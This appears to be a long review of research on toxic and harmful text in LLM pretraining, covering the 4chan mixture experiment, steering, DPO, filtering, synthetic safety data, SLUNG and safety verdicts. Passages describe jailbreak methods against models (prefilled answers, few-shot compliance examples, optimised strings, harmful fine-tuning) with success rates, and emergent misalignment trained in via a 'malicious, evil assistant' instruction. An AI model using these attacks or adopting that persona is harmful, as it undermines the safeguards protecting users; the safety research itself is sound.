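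The losses are also somewhat at odds with the proposed explanation. If 4chan text made toxicity less entangled with other concepts, steering should do less damage to general ability, but the same medium or strong setting did more damage in the 10% model. The explanation could still be right, because σ may be larger in that model, and the same α would then produce a larger shift. Testing the explanation would require comparing shifts of equal size or directly measuring which other concepts the steering disturbed.

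### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Most developers use supervised fine-tuning and some form of preference training anyway, so these results may matter more to them than the steering results. The two training methods gave very different results.

After supervised fine-tuning, the 10% model's toxicity score was 1.7 points lower than the clean model's on ToxiGen and 2.2 points lower on Real Toxicity Prompts, and its loss was 0.03 higher. Li and colleagues report no measure of variation for these scores, and with two training runs per mixture, gaps this small could easily be noise. Fine-tuning removed more toxicity from the 10% model than from the clean one, but most of the extra reduction only offset its higher starting toxicity.

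DPO gave the 10% model a much larger advantage. It lowered the score on Real Toxicity Prompts only from 31.15 to 29.67 in the clean model, but from 46.08 to 13.02 in the 10% model. The 10% model's loss afterwards was only 0.02 higher than the clean model's. No intervention on the clean model reached 13.02, and the closest, strong steering, ended with a loss of 2.88 instead of 2.73. So if the developer can choose the best intervention for each corpus, the 10% mixture is also better on Real Toxicity Prompts, although the two corpora tie at the higher losses with steering alone.

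It isn't clear why DPO should benefit so much more than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only good answers, while DPO also shows it answers to avoid, and a model that has learned more about abuse may make better use of the contrast. But Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their preference data, UltraFeedback, mainly concerns qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Because the effect is so large for general-purpose preference data, the experiment should be repeated with more training runs before anyone bases a data policy on it.

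### How much 4chan text

Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text increased to 10%. Above 10% it rose, but it stayed below the clean model's level even at the highest shares. The base models' toxicity kept rising up to a share of 20%, so one possible explanation is that steering had more toxicity to remove while the benefit of further examples levelled off.

The best share of toxic data also varies slightly with the detoxification method. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% (26.88, compared with 27.45 at 10%), while the Real Toxicity Prompts score was lowest at 10%. Li and colleagues chose the 10% model for their main comparison because it had the best ToxiGen score with steering, and then reported its results on the same test. Picking the best of several mixtures this way exaggerates the advantage somewhat, but it could hardly create a gap of 20 points.

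They advise developers to find the right share by experiment, which is sensible because it isn't obvious how the result applies to a larger corpus. The amount of C4 was fixed, so the share of 4chan text and the number of 4chan tokens rose together, and either could have caused the effect. The 10% mixture contained about two billion tokens of 4chan text. That is less than 0.01% of a corpus the size of Beam's, which has 23.8 trillion tokens, and even a strict filter would probably leave that much toxic text behind. But if the share is what matters, the developer of such a corpus would need more than two trillion tokens of similar text, several hundred times as much as the 25% mixture contained.

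If 37% of 4chan posts are toxic and toxic posts are of average length, making 4chan 10% of the mixture added a little under 4% toxic text. That is close to the toxic share of unfiltered Common Crawl, although the two figures come from different scorers and 4chan's abuse is probably more extreme than that on a typical toxic web page. A developer might therefore get some of the benefit by filtering less instead of adding 4chan text, but Li and colleagues did not train a model on unfiltered web text.

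### Missing controls

Adding 4chan posts to the 10% model's training data increased its toxicity, but also the total amount of text and the amount of conversation, slang and political argument. Any of these other changes might make a model respond better to steering or DPO. By Perspective's measure, 63% of the added posts were not toxic. The obvious control is a model trained on C4 plus the same amount of non-toxic forum text. Without it, the experiment shows that adding 4chan text helped, but not that the toxicity was responsible.

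The extra training is probably the lesser problem, because the 10% model had a slightly higher loss on web text than the clean model despite training for longer. Li and colleagues used checkpoints trained on equal numbers of tokens for the MMLU comparison, but they report no steering results for those checkpoints.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes such a control. The researchers trained very small language models on a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences reduced the models' bias significantly and harmed their performance slightly. For the control, the researchers dropped an equal number of non-toxic sentences instead. Performance fell by as much as before, but bias did not, so they could attribute the fall in bias to the removal of toxicity and the fall in performance to the smaller corpus. Their result favours filtering, but they measured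 the models straight after pretraining and did not test whether toxic text made bias easier to correct later.

### The toxicity scorer

Every toxicity score in the experiment comes from Perspective API, a free service run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and concludes that it relies too much on surface features of a text. The API systematically misses implicit hate, which needs background knowledge to recognise, and overrates the toxicity of harmless text that mentions certain identities. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

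These weaknesses matter most for ToxiGen, which was designed around implicit hate towards demographic groups. A steered model could lower its score by avoiding slurs and the names of groups while expressing the same prejudice in polite language. One reason to suspect this is that the toxicity direction in a model trained with 4chan text lay close to words for Jewish people. Li and colleagues report no human ratings of the continuations, so it is unclear how much of the 33-point drop under weak steering comes from less prejudice and how much from a change of vocabulary.

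Jigsaw also retrained the scorer without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored Real Toxicity Prompts with a later version and found 49% fewer toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark. This matters less for comparisons within the 4chan experiment, provided the researchers scored all the models at around the same time, but their scores are not comparable with those in older papers.

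### Steering compared with prompting

The largest advantages on ToxiGen came from activation steering, which other research has found to be a fairly weak way of controlling a model. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods could make a model include a given concept in its answers, using 500 concepts and two instruction-tuned Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so an answer that scored zero on any of them scored zero overall.

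Prompting averaged 0.894. Steering along the difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering along a probe's direction scored 0.098. Yet the probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts, which is further evidence that a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor for controlling it. The best steering method, which Wu and colleagues designed to learn detection and control together, scored 0.543.

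Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute these results. They studied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many separate features. With a better procedure for choosing and labelling features, steering came close to a standard fine-tuning method on the same benchmark but still fell short of prompting. They add that prompting has a built-in advantage on this benchmark because the models had been trained to follow instructions.

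The benchmark's results may also not carry over to the 4chan experiment. Wu and colleagues did not test inference-time intervention, and they tested adding a concept to an answer, not keeping one out. Li and colleagues prompted base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and in the 10% model even weak steering beat the prompt on both tests. But prompting improves as models grow. In the Gemma tests, its score rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to about 1.07 in the larger one, while most steering methods improved little or not at all.

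For a large instruction-tuned model, the prompting results may be a better guide than the steering results to how much a developer would gain by adding toxic text to the pretraining data. The 10% model still does better with prompting, by 6 points on Real Toxicity Prompts but only 3 on ToxiGen, compared with 20 on ToxiGen with weak steering.

Steering can also do damage that cross-entropy loss does not measure. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) found that steering a Llama model on traits such as self-awareness raised the average success rate of jailbreak attempts from 1.5% to 12.5%.

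### Scale and replication

The evidence from Li and colleagues is much narrower than the "definitive answer" they claim to give on whether to filter toxic data from a pretraining corpus. They trained two models per mixture, each with at most about a billion parameters, and studied a single trait with a single automated scorer. The models scored only a few points above chance on MMLU. A much larger model might learn a clear representation of toxicity from the small amount of abuse that filters leave behind, so adding more would bring no benefit. It might also respond so well to ordinary post-training that the difference between the corpora disappears. They tested only one model size, so their results show no trend from which to predict either outcome.

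As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a larger version of the experiment. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to repeating it at the original size, since each training run took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, so all 12 needed at most about 2,300 processor-hours. A modest extension could add the missing forum control and more training runs per mixture.

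Perspective API will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so the measurements cannot be repeated exactly after that. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million existing snippets of text, but the archive does not cover text from new models. Anyone who repeats the experiment later will need to score both the new and the original models' outputs with a different tool before comparing them.

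## Whether models trained only on safe text can recognise and refuse harm

The 4chan experiment tested whether toxic text in pretraining makes it easier to steer a model away from writing abuse. Other researchers make a similar argument about harmful requests, such as for help with a scam. To refuse these without also refusing harmless requests, a model must be able to tell the two apart. Safety training includes far fewer examples of harm than pretraining could. A model pretrained only on safe text might therefore learn a narrow rule in safety training, perhaps tied to particular phrases, and fail when a request looks different.

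Two steps in this argument are doubtful. A model could learn what a scam is from court reports and consumer advice without reading a scam. Safety training might also be enough by itself, at least for a large model.

### Three abilities

Papers on this question often treat three abilities as one: classifying a text as harmful or harmless, refusing a harmful request, and continuing to refuse after further training on something else (below, "retention"). Researchers measure classification by testing a model on labelled texts. They measure refusal and retention by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with.

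A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A base model that can classify abuse may still continue an abusive text. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, even if it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Two models that refuse equally often may behave very differently after a customer fine-tunes both on maths problems.

### Toxicity filters and classification

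Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually large experiment on how well models classify toxic text. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, they trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on variants of C4 and the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources. For some variants, they removed every document that Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold, which ranged from 0.95 (lenient) to 0.3 (strict). They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested it on further examples from the same collections. They also measured how often the models produced toxic text. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

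| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

Stricter filtering lowered both toxic generation and classification scores, but it lowered toxic generation far more. The strictest filter halved toxic generation and reduced classification scores by only about 5%. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples. On its hardest round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The original C4 blocklist had a worse trade-off than the classifier filter. It lowered classification scores as much as the 0.5 threshold did but cut toxic generation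 by only 25.6%.

Individual changes of one or two per cent mean little here, because the unfiltered C4 model's scores on one test differ by 1.9 points between two sets of results. The overall trend is more convincing, because classification performance also fell with each stricter threshold on the Pile, by up to 2.7%.

Strict filters also leave less text to learn from, but results from quality filters suggest that this is not the main cause. The strictest quality filter Longpre and colleagues tried, which favoured text like Wikipedia and books, kept only 46% of C4, less than any of the toxicity filters kept. Yet classification improved by 1.8%. Toxic generation also rose, by about 10%. The reason is unclear, since text rated high and low quality contained similar amounts of toxicity, and removing the best-rated text also raised toxic generation.

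Toxicity filters remove slang and heated argument along with abuse, so a filtered model might classify forum posts badly just because its training data contained few of them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They started from a late checkpoint of OLMo 1B, whose developers had filtered its corpus for toxicity, and repeated the last four billion tokens of its pretraining with some Reddit text mixed in. One version received 97 million tokens of non-toxic Reddit sentences, and another received 212 million tokens that included toxic sentences. They then trained linear probes to separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

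The probes did worst on the original model, and adding only non-toxic Reddit text did not help. Adding the toxic sentences did help, although that model was also trained on more than twice as much Reddit text. This comparison is close to the control missing from the 4chan experiment, but it tests classification instead of steering. Wang and colleagues also found that all the models classified toxicity better after instruction tuning, so post-training can supply some of what filtering removes.

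Together, these two experiments are fairly good evidence that models with about a billion parameters classify toxicity better if their training data includes toxic text. Neither experiment tested refusals.

### Replacing harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared removing harmful text with replacing it. They used the corpus that SmolLM2, a small open model, was trained on, including its educational web pages, mathematics and programming questions. Two classifiers scored web text for harm from 0 (suitable for everyone, including children) to 5 (such as hate speech or instructions for crimes), and the researchers took the higher score. They pretrained one model with 1.7 billion parameters on the raw text and another only on text that scored 0. For three more models, they kept the text that scored 0 and added one new kind of synthetic text at a time.

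The first addition was text rewritten by the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which turned pages that scored 1 to 3 into podcasts, textbook chapters, conversations or other formats for middle-school pupils. The model was prompted to keep the main ideas, explain why anything sensitive was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. In one example, a page showing a historical postcard of a racist killing became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why the picture is painful.

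Pages that scored 4 or 5 became refusal dialogues. In each one, a user makes a request based on the harmful page, and an assistant politely declines, explains the problem, and offers an alternative where possible. For instance, if a page promoted a scam, the user might ask for a message that tricks people into sending money. The assistant would decline, explain that fraud hurts people, and offer to describe how to spot a scam.

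For the moral-education data, Llama rewrote these dialogues as short web articles about the principle behind the refusal. The scam dialogue might become an article on honesty about money, with headings and no mention of a user or an assistant.

After pretraining, all five models went through instruction tuning that included examples of refusals. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested them with harmful requests. This test is realistic because customers with no bad intentions may fine-tune a model on harmless data, which often weakens its refusals.

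| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning | Average on nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Score 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The above and refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported |
| The above and moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

On 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, the model with the full set of safety measures gave helpful answers more often than the standard model did, so the low rates do not seem to come from refusing everything.

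### Why the safe subset did worse

Maini and colleagues say the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% happened because a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. A five-point gap is weak evidence for this. They report a single figure for each corpus and no measure of variation. With 300 test requests, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five, and with 1,000 requests about one time in forty. Neither estimate includes the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

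The filter also removed far more than harmful text. A page could score 1 for a mild swear word or a reference to alcohol, and 2 for a brief mention of politics or religion. Taking the higher of two scores made the filter even stricter. The safe-only model may therefore have learned less about the subjects of the test requests, in addition to having no harmful text in its training data.

The ability tests show no such loss, with averages of 42.7% and 42.8%, but they mostly cover science, common sense, trivia and arithmetic. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) later found a gap in factual recall using the same kinds of data. A safe-only model scored 6.0% on trivia questions, compared with 12.7% for a model that received the synthetic safety data from the start. The safe-only model was also the least safe of the base models compared.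 All the models trained on 600 billion tokens, so a shorter training run can't explain the difference.

A more basic problem is that the 43.8% was measured after the maths training, so it reflects how well the model retained its refusals. Right after safety tuning, Maini and colleagues compared the standard model with the one given the full set of safety measures, and they describe both attack success rates as near zero. (They also say that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled after the maths training, which would put its starting point closer to 10%.) At most, the experiment shows that refusals wear off somewhat faster in a model that has seen only the safest text, not that a model needs harmful text to learn to refuse.

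It also does not explain why they wear off. After the maths training, the safe-only model may have stopped recognising some requests as harmful, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway. Only the first would support the argument that a model has to know what harm looks like. Testing how well the model classified harmful requests before and after the maths training could have shown which happened.

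The rewritten text is more informative than the safe subset. The model trained on it did better than the model trained on raw text (33.6% versus 38.8%), even though the rewriting was meant to replace every harmful sentence. If that difference is real, a model can learn what it needs from descriptions of harm, and a developer who accepts the argument for exposure still has no reason to keep the original text. But the rewritten text also repeatedly explains why things are harmful. Separating the effect of the subject matter from that of the explanations would require a version rewritten in neutral language.

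The refusal dialogues are even weaker evidence about exposure, because they resemble the examples in safety tuning. Their benefit may come from more practice at refusing. Moral education brought the smallest of the three gains, 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting and 8.5 for the dialogues, although Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest. Each model built on the previous one, so adding the data in a different order might have changed these numbers.

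### Filtered models under attack

*Deep Ignorance*, a later paper by other researchers, tests two of the same instruction-tuned models from Maini and colleagues, one pretrained on ordinary text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The researchers fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tried 250 new requests. The filtered model was slightly more resistant. The five-point gap after maths training went the other way, though fine-tuning on harmful answers is a much more direct attack.

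The filtered model did substantially worse against few-shot prompting, in which an attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This is better evidence for the argument than the maths result, because the attack leaves the weights unchanged and so can't erase anything the model learned. A model with a weaker grasp of harm might follow the examples more readily, but this is a guess because the researchers did not test classification. Both models were fairly resistant to two other attacks, one that adds an optimised string of characters to the request and one that manipulates the model's activations.

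*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeLM, the finished model from Maini and colleagues, whose pretraining also used tags that mark harmful passages. SafeLM and a standard model that had received safety training only in post-training both refused almost all direct harmful requests. Both often failed to refuse when the attacker wrote the first few words of a compliant answer or added an optimised string to the request. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, both complied with more than 75% of harmful requests. The two models had different post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SafeLM's pretraining data. But it suggests that a low attack success rate after maths training is a poor guide to how a model responds to deliberate attacks.

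### Harmful answers from harmless facts

A model trained only on safe text may also work out a harmful answer from harmless facts, a failure unrelated to whether it can recognise harm. Li, Tang and colleagues studied this using 135-million-parameter models in a synthetic world of drugs and their effects. In that world, a sentence saying that a drug leads to heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug in answer to a request for something that causes heart failure counts as harmful.

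The researchers removed all harmful text from one model's corpus. Like the others, this model learned to refuse direct requests. But when an attacker supplied the beginning of the answer, it gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning the rate was 43.2%. It had evidently learned to produce harmful answers by reversing the side-effect warnings in its corpus. Removing the warnings as well brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73% to 54%.

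Rewriting did worse than filtering in this world, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, however, adding rewritten text lowered the attack success rate by ten points. One plausible reason for the difference is that rewriting can change the attitude a text expresses but preserves its facts, and here the facts make an answer harmful. For example, a sentence saying that it is dangerous to cause heart failure with a certain drug still states which drug causes it.

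*Deep Ignorance* proposes a similar distinction to explain why its own filtering of biological knowledge succeeded while filtering for toxicity has worked poorly. It suggests that exposure to harmful text helps only with propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, which a model can show without precise knowledge, and not with precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. The distinction fits the results so far, but the paper offers it as speculation, and nobody has tested it by filtering both kinds of text from the same corpus and running the same attacks. Refusal may also be easier for a filtered subject than for toxicity because, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out, the model only has to notice unfamiliar terms, while toxic text mostly uses familiar words.

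### Whether better classification leads to better refusals

The argument for exposure depends on the assumption that a model that classifies harm better will also refuse it more reliably. Li, Tang and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence for this. They trained models to judge their own answers as they write, adding a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each passage and stopping after an "unsafe" label. One version learned this only in post-training, while another was also pretrained on a corpus with these labels throughout. In a classification test, the first caught 80.4% of unsafe answers and the second caught 91.2%, with slightly more false alarms.

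The second version also resisted attacks better. When the researchers sorted the successful attacks by cause, the version without verdicts in pretraining had more often failed because it classified harmful text as safe. So for these models, poor classification leads to failed refusals. The link may be weaker in an ordinary model, which doesn't have to reach an explicit verdict before it continues.

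Both versions were trained on the same underlying text, so the comparison shows the value of labels, not of harmful content. It also suggests that the benefit of labels may shrink with scale. Across models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, the version not trained to judge text until post-training improved quickly as size increased, though it never caught up with the other. A much larger model might learn to classify harm well enough from post-training alone, but none of the experiments described here went beyond 4 billion parameters.

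## Keeping harmful text but changing how the model learns from it

A developer who wants a model to recognise harm without producing it can keep harmful text in the corpus but change how the model learns from it. In ordinary pretraining, a harmful sentence has two effects. The model learns to predict the sentence's words, which makes it more likely to write similar sentences. The sentence also serves as context for the text that follows, so the model has to extract some meaning from it. Several methods are meant to weaken the first effect and keep the second. Most of them rely on a classifier to find the harmful text, so they are affected by its errors, but a mistake does less damage than it does in filtering because a harmless page wrongly labelled as harmful at least stays in the corpus.

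### Labels in front of the text

The simplest method, called conditional pretraining, is to put a marker before each piece of training text to show what kind of text follows. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. They used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it depending on the score. The models learned from all the sentences and also learned which kind follows each marker. To get clean text from a trained model, the researchers started its output with the "good" marker.

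When the conditional model wrote without any other prompt, its average toxicity was 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way. Filtering gave the second-lowest toxicity. The conditional model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at guessing the last word of a passage, while the filtered model was worse. Korbak and colleagues then searched for prompts that would draw out toxic text. The conditional model's toxicity stayed well below the ordinary model's, but it was still rising after ten rounds of the search, with no sign of levelling off.

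Models given the markers only in the last half or last tenth of training were clearly more toxic than the model given them throughout. This is some evidence for starting early, but the models that started late were also trained on fewer labelled sentences, so the amount of labelling may matter more than the timing.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested plain-English labels on models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They scored 2,000-token passages with Perspective API, treating scores of at least 0.5 as toxic and scores below 0.1 as non-toxic. They tried two methods: MEDA puts "toxicity: 0.5" or "toxicity: 0.1" in front of the passage, while INST uses a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." They left some passages in each group unlabelled, along with everything that scored between the two thresholds, so about two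 thirds of the INST corpus had no labels.

The main measure was the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt would be toxic. With the non-toxic label in front of the prompt, INST lowered this chance by 61% and MEDA by 54%. Filtering, which replaced the toxic passages with non-toxic ones, lowered it by only 17%. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 70% for INST and 20% for filtering, so the advantage of labels did not shrink as model size increased over this range.

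Nearly all the benefit depends on using the label at inference. Without it, INST reduced toxicity by only about 7%, which is 54 percentage points less than with the label and also less than filtering achieved. A company that runs the model itself can add the label to every request, but anyone who downloads the model can leave it out or, as Prabhumoye and colleagues point out, use the toxic label to get toxic text.

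Their results also complicate the argument that models need toxic text to recognise toxicity. On four tests of detecting offensive language, the filtered models did 2.5% better than the ordinary ones, while the labelled models did 1.3% and 1.4% better. Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, found losses with toxicity filters. One possible reason for the difference is that the filter here removed only about 4% of the passages, and the researchers replaced them with other text. When they removed toxic documents from a small model's corpus without replacing them, detection fell by 8%.

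These two methods were also the labelling baselines in the 4chan experiment, where weak steering of the model trained with 10% 4chan text beat both. Li and colleagues describe MEDA as attaching the exact Perspective API score to each text. When Prabhumoye and colleagues tested exact scores on their smallest model, the chance of toxic output fell by 7%, compared with 36% for the two fixed values. If the 4chan experiment used exact scores, it understates how well labels can work.

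### A tag for the model to predict

Developers can also train a model to predict a label for harmful text. Maini and colleagues inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in harmful passages, until tags made up 5% of each passage. Harmless text never contained the tag, so the model learned to give it a higher probability when the surrounding text was harmful. A developer can use that probability as a built-in warning.

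Their decoding method, Safe Beam Search, adds a step to ordinary beam search, which keeps several partial answers (beams) at once, extends each with its most likely next tokens, and retains the most probable results. For every extended answer, Safe Beam Search also computes the probability that the next token would be the tag, and it discards the half of the answers with the highest tag probability. It then keeps the most probable of the remaining answers. Generation takes more compute because each candidate needs an extra prediction at each step.

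After fine-tuning on maths problems, the model that had seen tags in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining, the rate was about 30%. They conclude that the tags have to be part of pretraining.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of timing. The 8% figure matches the result for the complete recipe, which also included the rewritten text, refusal dialogues and moral education. Those additions reduced the rate from 38.8% to 20.0% without any tags. If the 8% model had them and the 30% model did not, they account for much of the gap. A fair test would give both models the same data and vary only the timing of the tags.

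The random placement is another weakness. Li, Tang and colleagues point out that a tag may come before the harmful words it is supposed to mark, so the model doesn't learn to judge what it has just read. The method also works much less well with ordinary decoding. Even with Safe Beam Search, the model complied with more than 60% of harmful requests after an attacker fine-tuned it on harmful answers.

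### Inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning has a technique similar to labelling. Training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and removed it after training. The resulting models still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer malicious answers elsewhere. This is probably because the instruction already makes the bad behaviour unsurprising, so training changes the model's general character less. Another 2025 paper with the same main title reports that instructions work better the more strongly they bring out the unwanted behaviour before training.

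The unwanted behaviour may still appear under other prompts. In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave misaligned answers 2% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. With some system prompts, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 13% of the time.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea in a late stage of pretraining and replaces the instruction with a new "quarantine" marker. The model was markedly safer when the researchers left the marker out of the loss, so that the model learned to respond to the marker without learning to write it. The researchers don't know why. Safe Beam Search, by contrast, only works if the model has learned to predict the method's tag.

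### Leaving harmful words out of the loss

A developer can also keep the harmful text exactly as it is and change what the model learns to predict. Wang and colleagues, whose Reddit experiment featured in the previous section, developed a method called SLUNG, short for "Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate". A classifier marks each token xᵢ as high-risk (lᵢ = 1) or low-risk (lᵢ = 0). The model then minimises this loss:

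L = −Σᵢ [ lᵢ · f(xᵢ) + (1 − lᵢ) · log p(xᵢ) ]

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to token xᵢ after reading everything before it. For low-risk tokens, this is the usual cross-entropy. For high-risk tokens, the developer chooses f, and Wang and colleagues tested two versions:

- Masked: f(xᵢ) = 0, so the model gets no reward or penalty for its prediction.
- Unlikelihood: f(xᵢ) = log(1 − p(xᵢ)), so the model gets a penalty for expecting the token.

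Suppose the model gives a slur a probability of 0.2. In ordinary training, the slur adds 1.61 to the loss, and training reduces this by making the slur more probable. In the masked version, the slur adds nothing. In the unlikelihood version, it adds 0.22, which training can reduce only by making the slur less probable.

In both versions, the slur stays in the model's context. If a calm reply follows, the model has to predict the reply from that context, which encourages it to represent what the slur means. The method therefore needs harmless text after the harmful text. If every token in a document is high-risk, masking them all has the same effect as deleting the document.

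The researchers tested both versions in the Reddit experiment, which repeated the end of OLMo 1B's pretraining with Reddit text mixed in. The 212 million tokens of Reddit text came from documents that OLMo's toxicity filter would have rejected, though nearly half were in sentences rated non-toxic. The researchers trained each version three times, with a different selection of Reddit text each time. They probed the models for recognition and also measured the toxicity of their continuations of 2,000 prompts.

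Training on only the non-toxic Reddit text did not improve the model's recognition of toxicity. Ordinary training on all the Reddit text did, but it also made the model write significantly more toxic text than any other version. Both SLUNG versions recognised toxicity better than that model and wrote much less toxic text, and they kept their advantage after instruction tuning.

The masked version seems the better choice if the classifier makes many mistakes. The unlikelihood version penalises harmless text that the classifier marks as toxic, so Wang and colleagues applied it only to sentences with a toxicity score above 0.99. Even so, its loss on harmless Reddit text was about 0.04 higher than the masked version's. When Wang and colleagues increased the toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens in shorter runs, the masked model kept getting better at recognising toxicity, and its output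 became only slightly more toxic.

A second experiment tested whether a model can learn about something it does not name. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk.

| Training | Answers that contain a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| SLUNG, masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
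| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model's answers contain so many names because it copies them from the questions. The SLUNG models mostly avoided the names, for instance by writing "she", but still learned most of the facts. This is what a developer wants for a trait such as using slurs, but it would be a failure for dangerous knowledge, because the model could still explain a procedure without naming it. Removing knowledge requires masking the facts themselves, as Rathi and Radford do.

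Wang and colleagues did not test whether SLUNG makes a model easier to correct later. They did not apply activation steering or preference optimisation, and they left resistance to jailbreaks for future work. The toxic text also appeared only at the very end of pretraining. A masked model might be harder to turn toxic, since it has not been trained to write abuse, but a small amount of fine-tuning might equally be enough to teach it.

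The choice of tokens also matters, because text that a classifier labels toxic isn't necessarily the text that makes a model toxic. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) instead use a technique called influence functions to estimate how much each training token contributes to the model's toxic output, then suppress the effect of the worst tokens during training. The standard version of the technique failed to find the harmful data, so they had to adapt it. A smaller model can make the estimates for a larger one, which reduces the computation needed.

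### Safety verdicts in the corpus

Another option is to still train the model to predict harmful text, but add a judgement after it. Li, Tang and colleagues do this in Safety Reflection Pretraining, the method described in the previous section for training models to rate their own answers. They divide every document into segments of up to about 100 words, ending at a full stop where possible, and a small safety classifier rates each segment. After each segment they insert the verdict "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. They add an end-of-text marker after an unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there.

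Post-training uses the same format. Each example answer begins with a verdict on the user's request and includes more verdicts throughout. At inference, the model writes the verdicts itself, with ordinary decoding. So even if an attacker gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the model checks again about 100 words later.

In the synthetic world of drugs and side effects, attack success rates were 30.6% and 43.2% with filtering alone. Adding verdicts to the filtered corpus reduced them to 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on permitted questions rose slightly, to 75%. So verdicts helped even with harmful conclusions that the model had worked out from harmless facts, and that no filter could have found in the corpus.

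The researchers also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. After further training on maths problems, the model with verdicts complied with almost no harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it complied with 7% of them, while a standard model and the one from Maini and colleagues each complied with more than 75%.

These results assume that the developer controls the fine-tuning service. The researchers mixed about 30 examples from the model's original supervised fine-tuning into the attacker's data and started each reply with the marker that introduces a verdict. An attacker with the weights would do neither. Without these two measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. The model has no other defense once it stops writing verdicts or following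 them.

### First-person reflections

A verdict marks a text as unsafe but doesn't show the model what an assistant should think about it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections in the voice of the assistant they wanted. They wrote a constitution setting out the assistant's values. A language model then read the beginning of a training document and wrote a reflection on it, citing the relevant articles of the constitution. The reflections average 53 tokens and appear at a random point in the document, after the same marker that later introduces the assistant's replies in chats.

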